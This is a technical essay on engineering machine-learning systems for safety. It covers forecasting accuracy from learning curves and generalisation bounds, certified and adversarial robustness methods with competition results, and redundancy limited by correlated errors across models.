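Developers can have a reason for choosing a model and training procedure before they measure any results, and they record that reason in a log. They might choose a neural network because such networks are good at extracting features from images, or stop training early so that the model doesn't learn noise. Hawkins's detector starts from a network that had already been used in a self-driving truck, on the grounds that roads look much the same from both vehicles. The team then trains many candidates and chooses by measurement, keeping one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms.

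Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, divide a model's error into three parts, which helps in deciding what to change:

- Approximation error arises because even the best model of the chosen type can't match the true relation between inputs and answers.
- Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample, so the model that fits them best is not the best one overall.
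- Optimisation error arises because training may settle on a model that doesn't fit even the training data as well as it could.

High error on the training data suggests a problem with the type of model or the training procedure. If the training error is low but the test error is high, more data should help. To find out which data to collect, the team has to break the errors down by condition. It can then collect more pictures for the conditions where the model does poorly, such as rainy nights in the earlier example or bright sunlight in an example from AMLAS.

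The retrained model then needs to be tested again in every condition, because training adjusts all the parameters together. Kuwajima and colleagues cite the rule of thumb "Change Anything Change Everything". Adding a thousand pictures of bright sunlight may also improve or worsen the model's performance at night. For the final check, AMLAS calls for a separate set of verification data that the developers never see. Hawkins has people outside the development team build this set and include difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

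All this gives engineers reasons for their choices, but no figure for the accuracy that will result.

### Forecasting from learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as the training data grow, and it does give such a figure. Researchers usually fit it with a power law,

error ≈ a·n^(−b) + c,

where n is the number of training examples, a sets the scale, b sets how fast the error falls, and c is a floor that no amount of the same kind of data will get below.

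Suppose a classifier's error falls from 8% with 10,000 examples to 5% with 40,000, and the target is 2%. If error follows the power law an^(−b) + c, where n is the number of examples and c is zero, then four times the data multiplies the error by 5/8, so b = ln(8/5) / ln 4, or about 0.34. Cutting the error from 5% to 2%, a factor of 2.5, takes 2.5^(1/b), or about 15, times the data. The team can therefore estimate from its first 40,000 examples that it needs about 600,000 in total, before paying for the rest.

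The answer depends heavily on the floor. Each row below fits the two measurements exactly:

| Floor c | Exponent b | Examples needed for 2% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.34 | 600,000 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 1.2 million |
| 1.5% | 0.45 | 3.1 million |
| 2% | 0.50 | No number is enough |

Two measurements can't determine three unknowns, and a third may not help much. With 160,000 examples, the curve with no floor predicts an error of 3.1%, and the curve with a floor of 2% predicts 3.5%. Chance alone typically moves the measured error on a test set of 10,000 images by about 0.2 points either way, so even after quadrupling its data, the team could hardly tell whether its target was possible.

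Wrong labels are a common cause of a floor. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect model will have a measured error of about 1%. Mistakes in the training labels can create a real floor if they follow a pattern. For instance, a model will learn to ignore partly hidden pedestrians if the labellers always missed them. In either case, the remedy is to correct the labels. If the floor is 1% and comes entirely from labels that the team can correct without changing the rest of the curve, the team would then need about 220,000 examples to reach 2% error, instead of 1.2 million.

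The evidence on how well such forecasts work is mixed. *Logistic regression models for patient-level prediction based on massive observational data* (2020) found that a power law fitted its learning curves extremely well within the range of the data, but left open whether the curves could be extended beyond it. According to *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022), several kinds of curve are suitable for estimating accuracy, but a small error in the forecast accuracy can produce a large error in the estimate of how much data is needed. In the example above with no floor, reaching an error of 2.2% would take 450,000 examples and reaching 2% would take 600,000. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) improved on the single power law in most cases by joining two curves, because error often falls differently when data are very scarce. Standard statistical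 formulas for sample size do worse. They ignore the model, and *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reports that one failed to predict how much data was necessary.

For language models, the same kind of curve, called a scaling law, relates error to the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. Developers fit these curves to small models, then use the forecasts to design a large model that they can afford to train only once. One resulting rule is to train on about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, for every parameter, so a model with a billion parameters gets 20 billion tokens. But the curves are best at forecasting the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a weaker guide to whether it will do a particular job correctly.

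### Generalisation bounds

A learning curve is an observed pattern, and it can break. A generalisation bound is a theorem, which limits how far a model's true error rate can exceed its error rate on the training data. The simplest version concerns a finite set H of |H| possible models. If n training examples are independent draws from the conditions of use, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

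true error − training error ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The proof starts with one model chosen before anyone looks at the data. The chance that its training error is more than t below its true error is at most e^(−2nt²). The chance that this happens to any of the |H| models is at most |H| times as large. Setting |H|·e^(−2nt²) equal to δ and solving for t gives the formula. The term ln|H| appears because training chooses among |H| models, and having more models makes it more likely that some bad model fits the data by luck.

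This bound is too loose to be useful for neural networks. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With a million training examples and δ = 5%, the bound is √(22,000,000 / 2,000,000), or about 3.3. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the theorem is true but uninformative here. It would take more than four billion examples for the theorem to guarantee a gap of at most five percentage points.

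Newer bounds avoid this problem by using the length of each model's own description. For a model that fits into L bits, L·ln 2 replaces ln|H|, so this term can be small even for a network with millions of parameters if a short file is enough to reconstruct it. The first useful bounds for neural networks date from 2017. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that by 2022 compression had yielded a bound of 40.9% on the error of MobileViT, an image classifier, on ImageNet. That is far better than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which would be wrong 99.9% of the time, but it is still too high for engineers to rely on.

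Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, got much closer to usable figures. They took five existing models that judge whether a chatbot's response is safe, left the original parameters unchanged, and trained only a small adjustment to each. Since the original model is fixed in advance, only the adjustment counts towards the description length. The smallest adjustment, to a model with 8 billion parameters, took up 80 bits. At that length, the simple formula gives a gap of about one percentage point on the largest of their four datasets, which has about 300,000 examples.

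On that dataset, an ordinary adjustment took between 0.8 and 28 million bits to describe, and the bound on the error rate was 1.000, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. The compressed adjustments lowered the bound to between 0.169 and 0.226, but raised the judges' test error by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. The method also gave informative bounds on a dataset of only 792 examples.

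A plain test set is still hard to beat. A finished model counts as a single hypothesis, so ln|H| is zero, and 10,000 held-out examples put its true error within about 1.2 points of its test error. The simple formula gives a margin of 8.7 points for 200 held-out examples and 19 points for an 80-bit adjustment trained on 792 examples. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula, but a team that can spare a few hundred labelled examples will usually learn more by testing on them, and it can keep the more accurate, uncompressed model. The bounds do add an explanation. Their tightness depended much more on the description length of the adjustment than on the size of the judge, so a team that wants such a guarantee has a reason to choose a small adjustment before it starts training.

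*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to language models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. It too compresses only the change that training makes to the parameters.

### Choosing data before training

Very short descriptions also exist for whole language models. In *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), a "student" model generates candidates for its own training data, and a "teacher" trained on real text picks which ones the student will learn from. Anyone with the list of picks can repeat the training and rebuild the student. The list is short because a pick takes many bits only where teacher and student disagree. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the list takes close to one bit per parameter, or about 0.05 bits per training token, compared with 1.6 for ordinary 32-bit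 parameters. The number of bits per training token fell as the models grew, up to and beyond a billion parameters, so the bounds on the student's error in predicting the next token became tighter. These bounds don't apply to the teacher.

Qiu and colleagues also use the description length to measure how much a model can learn from a dataset, and suggest it as a principled way to select data. Given five billion tokens of each kind, models learned almost nothing from random strings or endless repetition, more from images, and most from text. This order is sensible, but it falls far short of showing that the measure can predict which of two sets of road pictures would produce a better detector.

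When a model trained on the same 100 million tokens several times, its training error kept falling, but after about one pass the penalty for its growing description rose faster than the error fell. The guaranteed limit on its true error therefore got worse, which is a reason to look for new text before reusing the old. This doesn't prove that the model got worse, since the limit can loosen while the true error keeps falling.

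Both results are available only after training. Finding the description length requires running the training, which takes about 2.3 times the usual computation, and Lamb and colleagues' bounds require the finished model's training error. By the definitions used here, such bounds are mostly measurement. Learning curves are closer to design, because they estimate the accuracy of a model that doesn't exist yet and how much data to obtain for it.

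Even an excellent forecast of this kind covers only the average error across all conditions. In the driving example from Kuwajima and colleagues, rainy nights make up 10% of the environment. A system could fail on a fifth of all rainy-night cases, make no other mistakes, and match a forecast of 2% error exactly. A team can fit a separate learning curve for each condition, and for a safety-critical system it probably should. But 40,000 examples in those proportions would include only 4,000 from rainy nights, so the rainy-night curve would be much less certain, and it would still cover only the average across rainy nights. Neither method covers a change in conditions. Lamb and colleagues limit their guarantee to the chatbot, settings and kinds of prompt that produced their data.

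A bridge engineer can work out which beam will give way first and under what load, but someone who designs a training set can at best estimate how many errors the model will make, without knowing which inputs will cause them. Under AMLAS, developers therefore have to claim only that the data make it possible to train a model that meets the safety requirements, not that the data guarantee it.

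## Designing a model to be robust

More and better data lower a model's average error, but they don't show which inputs will still cause mistakes. Robustness methods address mistakes that occur when an input changes in a stated way. Some only make such mistakes rarer, while others produce certificates but usually reduce accuracy, take more computing time, or both.

### Augmentation and worst-group training

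Data augmentation means adding altered copies of the training examples and keeping their labels. If a camera will have to work in fog, the team overlays artificial fog on its clear pictures and trains on both. A picture of a pedestrian keeps its label when fog is added, so the team gets another correct example without having to photograph or label it. Augmentation takes some computing time, and the team has to work out which alterations leave the label correct. Mirroring a picture of a cat is harmless, but mirroring a road sign can turn "keep left" into "keep right".

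The team has good reason to expect fewer errors in fog, but much less reason to expect fewer in snow. Artificial fog may also differ from real fog in ways that affect a network but not a person.

Worst-group training changes the objective instead of the data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss measures how wrong the model's output is on one example. A model can reach a low average loss and still do badly on a small group, such as rainy nights. Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

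minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g for the average loss on group g. In practice, the training program keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high, so the group's examples count for more in the next update.

Worst-group training supports a modest guarantee about overall error. Suppose a detector's true error rate is 1% by day and 6% by night. Its overall error is a weighted average of the two, so it can't exceed 6% whatever the mix of day and night. If worst-group training lowers the night rate to 3% and lets the day rate rise to 2%, the maximum overall error drops to 3%. But this limit holds only for mixtures of the groups that the team listed, and only while conditions within each group stay the same, so it no longer applies when it first snows. The method also needs group labels, and a network can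 reduce its training loss on 200 rainy-night pictures to almost zero by memorising them.

### Adversarial training

Random alterations do little against an attacker, who will look for the most harmful one. In adversarial training, the training program looks for it too. The objective is

minimise over θ: average over examples (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(f(x′), y) ],

where S(x) is the perturbation set around x. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits this min–max form to Madry and colleagues, along with the usual setting for CIFAR-10, which lets every pixel value change by up to 8/255, or eight brightness levels. The training loop works like this:

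1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point in its perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved further than the limit allows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often about ten times.
5. Update the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.

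This loop computes eleven gradients per update instead of the usual one, so training takes roughly ten times as long. The trained model needs no extra computation to make predictions.

Because of step 4, the result is only an empirical claim. Ten steps will find a harmful image, but not necessarily the most harmful one. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The training loss can be low even when the loop has missed harmful images nearby. The team has to attack the finished model to measure its robustness, and a stronger attack could still lower the measured value.

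Using fewer steps to search for adversarial examples during training saves computation, but it can leave a network with no accuracy under larger perturbations. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) used AutoAttack to test networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, at four perturbation sizes. At the smallest size, a network trained with a one-step search had 22.7% accuracy, compared with 23.8% for one trained with ten steps. At the largest, the one-step network's accuracy fell to zero, while the ten-step network kept 4.1%. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns more generally that a model can overfit to the kind of attack used in its training.

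Adversarial training has held up better than most other defences, and it improves with scale. Brau and colleagues report that the highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is 74%, from a model that trained on 300 million synthetic images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Their fitted trend levels off at around 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many, so scaling alone will not achieve it.

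### Certified training with interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces the search by finding a range for each number the network computes, wide enough to contain every value that number can take across the permitted inputs.

If a neuron computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ and both inputs can be anywhere in [0.4, 0.6], the smallest z comes from the smallest x₁ and the largest x₂, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. The largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, so z is always positive. Many networks pass z through a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Here the ReLU has no effect, and the neuron outputs 2x₁ − x₂ for every permitted input. With inputs anywhere in [0.2, 0.8], z would range from −0.4 to 1.4, and the ReLU would set some values to zero and leave others unchanged.

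The program carries these ranges through to the last layer, where it gets a range of possible scores for each class. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the answer. This guarantee is called a certificate, and producing it takes only about twice as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

Certified training includes these worst-case scores in the loss to widen the gap between them. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues reported in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019) that this was fast and worked much better than researchers had expected.

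The weakness is that the ranges grow too wide as they pass through the layers. For example, suppose a second neuron computes w = 2x₁ + x₂, which lies in [1.2, 1.8], and a neuron in the next layer computes w − z. This equals 2x₂, so it lies in [0.8, 1.2]. Interval arithmetic subtracts the highest z from the lowest w, and the lowest z from the highest w, and gets [0.4, 1.6], which is three times too wide. The lowest w requires x₁ = 0.4 and the highest z requires x₁ = 0.6, but the intervals don't record that both neurons share the same x₁. If seven successive layers each tripled the width, the final ranges would be about 2,000 times too wide and would overlap for almost any image.

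More elaborate shapes lose less precision. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) gives an example in which x₁ lies in [0, 2], x₂ lies in [1, 3], and part of their variation has a common source. Intervals place 2x₁ − x₂ between −3 and 3. A zonotope, a shape that records the common source, narrows this range to between −2 and 2 but requires more computation.

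Interval training works despite this because it steers the network towards parameters that keep the ranges narrow. Such parameters are a small part of those available, and the restriction lowers accuracy. The best recent networks are trained with a mix of interval bounds and adversarial training. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give results for one such network on CIFAR-10 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The version for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel is right on 83.5% of unaltered pictures and provably robust on 66.0%. For the 8/255 version, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%.

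### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. When the input changes slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies mostly overlaps the old one, so the share of copies assigned to each class can change only slightly, however erratic the original classifier is.

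The exact result concerns Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Let the noise be normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading class, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. When the input moves a distance d, Φ⁻¹(p_A) can fall by at most d/σ, and Φ⁻¹(p_B) can rise by at most d/σ. The gap between them closes at a rate of at most 2/σ, so the answer cannot change within the radius

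R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. In a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of that size could alter one of the 3,072 pixel values by 163 brightness levels, or all of them by about three.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the certificate is statistical. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the leading class, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, so p_B could be as high as 0.13 and the certified radius drops to 0.56. Even then, up to one certificate in 1,000 could be wrong because of an unlucky sample. Larger radii need many more copies. If all 1,000 agree, the largest radius that can be certified at this confidence is about 1.2, and 100,000 unanimous copies raise it only to about 1.9.

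Classifying all these copies makes smoothing slow, and the noise makes pictures harder to recognise. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also causes more wrong votes. To reduce the effect of the noise, researchers usually clean each copy with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately, and raised certified accuracy by training the classifier to handle these errors. Because certification takes so much computation, researchers often certify only a few pictures. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250 from ImageNet, few enough that chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about three points.

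### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A network's layers can also be designed to limit how much its output changes when its input changes, which removes the need for votes. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input a distance d never moves the output by more than L·d, so the output of a 1-Lipschitz network moves by at most d.

The certificate follows in a few lines. The network's output is a list of class scores, and the margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. When the input moves a distance d, the list of scores also moves by at most d. The quickest way to shrink the margin is to lower the highest score and raise the runner-up by d/√2 each, since √(d²/2 + d²/2) = d. That reduces the margin by √2·d. The answer therefore cannot change until √2·d reaches the margin, and the certified radius is

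R = margin/√2.

If "pedestrian" scores 2.0 and the next-highest class scores 1.4, the margin is 0.6 and R ≈ 0.42. The program computes this certificate from a single ordinary prediction, without sampling.

A large margin is weak evidence that an ordinary network is robust, because its scores can change much faster with the input than those of a Lipschitz-bounded network. Brau and colleagues compared one network of each kind on the same CIFAR-10 picture. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but changing the picture by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. The Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of 0.24, which means that no smaller change could alter its classification.

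Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so engineers multiply the layers' constants to get an upper bound. If each of 20 layers can stretch a distance by a factor of 1.5, the bound is over 3,300, which is too large for the certificates to be useful. Designers therefore build layers that do not stretch distances, typically from orthogonal matrices, which only rotate and reflect. They can penalise stretching during training, which takes little compute but enforces the limit only approximately. They can also compute each matrix with a formula that guarantees it never stretches distances, or restrict the training steps so that every update leaves the matrix orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used the last method to train networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas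 most earlier systems had at most 32 million.

Of the methods here, this is the closest to engineering design, although the team still has to train the network to produce large margins. It has two serious drawbacks. The restriction makes learning harder, and it rules out standard attention layers, the main component of today's language models, because nothing bounds how fast their output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network certified at radii comparable to those of other image classifiers.

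The certificates also depend on the software that computes them. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed program that certified 98.4% of a test set of handwritten digits at a distance of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded more often than would be possible if the certificates were correct. A common method for estimating how much a layer stretches its inputs approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and every radius too large. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers to save time, so its guarantee depends on rounding errors staying small throughout.

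### Verifying a finished network

A formal verifier tries to determine whether an existing network is robust at a given input, even if the network was not trained with verification in mind. Verification measures the network's robustness but does not improve it. ISO/IEC 24029, an international standard series on the robustness of neural networks, covers such methods.

Most leading verifiers begin with bounds like those above. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier picks a neuron whose sign is uncertain and splits the problem into a positive case and a negative case. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case, finds an altered input that changes the answer, or runs out of time. Thirty uncertain neurons can produce a billion cases. Interval training and Lipschitz limits avoid this growth by producing networks for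 which a simple bound is tight enough.

The annual competition organised by Ladner and colleagues gives the best picture of what verifiers can handle. These are the results of the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Attention-based classifiers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
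| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier answered every question about VGG-16, a large and old image classifier, though some of those questions let only one pixel change. It failed on over a third of the questions about the attention-based classifiers, which are nearly 2,000 times smaller, even though those questions let each pixel change by just one brightness level. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed the questions about the attention-based classifiers and left out most of those that simpler methods could settle. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these questions. Its result needs checking, because very few of the questions have known counterexamples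 that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition.

For language models, the proofs cover much less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computed bounds for attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. These bounds don't prove anything about the text that the model writes, and current models are far larger.

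Verification can run out of time even on networks trained to make their robustness easier to prove. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 verification questions about six such networks, of which 2,994 were not answered within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each. One of the CIFAR-10 networks came in a standard and a wide version. At a perturbation size of 2/255, the standard version has 66.0% certified accuracy and 6.6% of cases undecided, so its robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. The wide version's robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%, so we can't tell from these results which version is more robust.

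Verifiers are becoming easier to build, though. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, to build the verifier that came second in the competition, and it took them two months.

### Accuracy on clean, attacked and altered pictures

Certified accuracy can't exceed true robust accuracy, which can't exceed attacked accuracy, as long as all three allow the same changes to the input. Published results seldom allow the same changes, because researchers usually measure a change by its largest effect on any pixel for adversarial and interval training, and by Euclidean distance for smoothing and Lipschitz networks.

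The table combines results from Ladner and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026). For interval training, "attacked" is the share of pictures for which the verifier found no counterexample. A dash under "attacked" means the figure lies between the other two.

| Pictures | Permitted change | Method | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
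|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | Adversarial training | 86.4% | 48.1% | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | Interval training | 57.2% | 36.8% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per pixel | Interval training | 83.5% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | distance 36/255 | Lipschitz network | 92.7% | – | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | distance 108/255 | Lipschitz network | 92.7% | – | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | distance 36/255 | Lipschitz network | 57.0% | – | 41.2% |
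| ImageNet | distance 1 | Lipschitz network | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |

The adversarially trained network in the first row is typical for its size, and the 74% record is for the same setting. So at 8/255, the best accuracy under attack is about twice the best certified accuracy shown here.

A distance of 36/255 is far smaller than a change of 8/255 per pixel, despite the larger number. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, it changes each value by about two-thirds of one brightness level. Changing every value by eight levels is a distance of 1.74, four times the largest CIFAR-10 distance in the table. A certificate for a distance also implies one per pixel, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that converting smoothing certificates in this way has given some of the best per-pixel guarantees. But for a picture,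 the distance certificate needs a very large radius to give a useful per-pixel guarantee.

RobustBench, a leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, lists 30 ImageNet models at 4/255 per pixel, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a distance of about 6, so their scores also can't be compared with the certified figures.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

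According to one argument, making a model robust must reduce its accuracy. Suppose a picture contains two clues to its class. The overall shape gives the right answer 90% of the time, and no small change to the picture affects it. A faint texture gives the right answer 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse it by shifting each pixel a little. Ordinary training will produce a model that relies on the texture, which makes it 99% accurate but not robust. A robust model has to ignore the texture, so it is only 90% accurate. Zhang and Sun add that where the classes themselves overlap, no classifier can be both right and robust on every example, however it is trained.

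One counterargument is that in many tasks the classes don't overlap. If every cat picture is more than 2ε away from every dog picture, a classifier can be always right and always robust by giving every point within ε of a picture that picture's label. On this view, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from having too little data and too small a network to find such a classifier, and it should shrink as both grow.

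Hu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 support parts of both arguments. With the ordinary training set, increasing the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding generated images to the training set raised the larger network's clean accuracy to 88.2% and its certified accuracy to 54.9%. With the data fixed, a designer has to give up some of one kind of accuracy to gain more of the other, and more data reduces this tradeoff.

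Certified accuracy rises slowly with more training data. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement from *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that each doubling of the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so gaining 20 points would take 16 times the data. Lipschitz networks are further behind on ImageNet, where the best one classifies 57.0% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 88.6% for the ordinary classifier used in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*.

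How much clean accuracy a robust model appears to lose also depends on the model it is compared with. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* calls the loss from its own addition modest, but its starting point is a network that has already lost clean accuracy through adversarial training. *VanillaBench* compares robust models with ordinary ones, including the most accurate on public leaderboards, and cautions that the leaderboard comparison also reflects differences in architecture.

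Every team building a model today has limited data, so it should expect robustness to small changes to lower accuracy on natural pictures, and to lower it more for a larger perturbation set. Nobody has shown that this tradeoff is unavoidable, but the loss can be large. For the two interval-trained networks, going from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 26 points.

### Beyond small changes to pixels

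The main objection to all the certificates above is that they cover the wrong changes. Rain, dirt on the lens and a new camera angle change many pixels by far more than eight brightness levels. A picture moved sideways by one pixel can be far from the original in Euclidean distance, although it shows the same scene. Very few pictures from a car's camera will lie within a certified distance of any test picture.

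Researchers reply that the methods of proof don't depend on pixel distance. One way to widen the perturbation set is to put a second network, called a generator, in front of the classifier. The generator changes a picture according to a few numbers, such as how far to slant a handwritten digit. The verifier treats the two networks as one and tries to prove that the answer stays correct for every setting of those numbers within a range. In the 2026 competition, several tools settled all 72 questions of this kind, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples.

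Something similar is possible for text. Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz method that measures distance in edits, so its certificate covers every way of inserting, deleting or replacing a certain number of characters. Another benchmark in the competition uses generated rewordings of a sentence that keep its meaning, each converted to a list of numbers. The task is to determine whether a classifier gives the same answer throughout the smallest box that contains them all. The winner proved 418 of 1,080 cases and found counterexamples for the other 662. Some of those counterexamples may be harmless, because most points in the box don't correspond to any sentence. The proofs may also miss some rewordings, because one that wasn't generated may fall outside the box.

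Proofs can cover natural kinds of change, but so far only small ones. In the competition's benchmark for indoor robots, the winner proved in 93 of 100 cases that the answer stays the same when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A robot's camera moves further than that whenever its motors run.

A wider perturbation set also brings back the need for empirical checks. Engineers can calculate whether two pictures differ by less than 8/255 per pixel, but they can check whether a generator produces every kind of rain that a car will meet only by comparing its output with real rain. If heavy rain looks different from anything the generator can make, the car may miss the pedestrian even though the proof is valid.

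Robustness to small changes is still worth having where someone may tamper with the input, because an attacker can choose the very changes that the certificate guarantees won't alter the prediction. To handle changes in weather or location, a team will usually gain more from augmentation and from data collected in the new conditions, although neither provides a proof of robustness.

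## Designing a system around a model that makes errors

Better data and robust training reduce a model's errors but don't eliminate them. If other parts of the system catch the remaining errors or limit their harm, the system can still meet a target that the model alone would miss.

### Redundancy and shared failures

Suppose a car has two channels for detecting pedestrians and brakes if either one detects somebody. Each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, only one pedestrian in a million is missed by both channels.

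In practice, something such as fog can defeat both channels at once. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines a common-cause failure as two or more items failing within a specified time because of a single shared cause. Engineers often allow for this with a number β, which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains as the share of a component's failure rate that comes from shared causes. If β is 10%, shared causes defeat both channels in

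0.1 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

of cases. The other failures coincide by chance less than once in a million, so the pair fails about once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as independence would suggest. A third channel with the same weakness to fog would hardly help. Each added channel also brings its own false alarms, because the car brakes whenever any channel reports a pedestrian.

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts the 1986 Knight–Leveson experiment, which tested this. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a few kinds of mistake caused most of the shared failures. Later work found that using several versions can still improve reliability.

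The benefit can be expressed as redundancy effectiveness, which *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines as the fraction of the gain expected under independence that voting between versions delivers. The same ratio for the car's two channels is 90%, even though the pair fails 100 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. The failure rate itself is therefore a better measure when the target is demanding.

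Networks trained on the same data share many of their errors. In D'Amour and colleagues' study of underspecification, each copy of ResNet-50 was wrong on 24.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and two copies gave different answers on 16%. Two copies always differ when exactly one is wrong, so that happens on at most 16% of pictures. The two error rates add up to 48.2%, which counts shared errors twice, so both copies must be wrong on at least (48.2 − 16)/2 = 16.1% of pictures, or two-thirds of each copy's errors. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 5.8%. Some of the pictures that both get wrong probably have wrong labels, which a second network can't fix.

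Using models from different companies protects against errors less than one might hope, because the models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% at random. Models from the same developer agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. Part of the agreement must come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting. But a system that flags disagreements between two models would still miss 60% of the cases in the first comparison where both were wrong.

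Majority votes suffer from the same problem. Fifteen independent models that were each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority 99.6% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 real models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. (Weaker models also dragged the vote down, so correlation doesn't explain the whole gap.)

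Language models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unlikely event surprises every forecaster, but 0.77 is still high.

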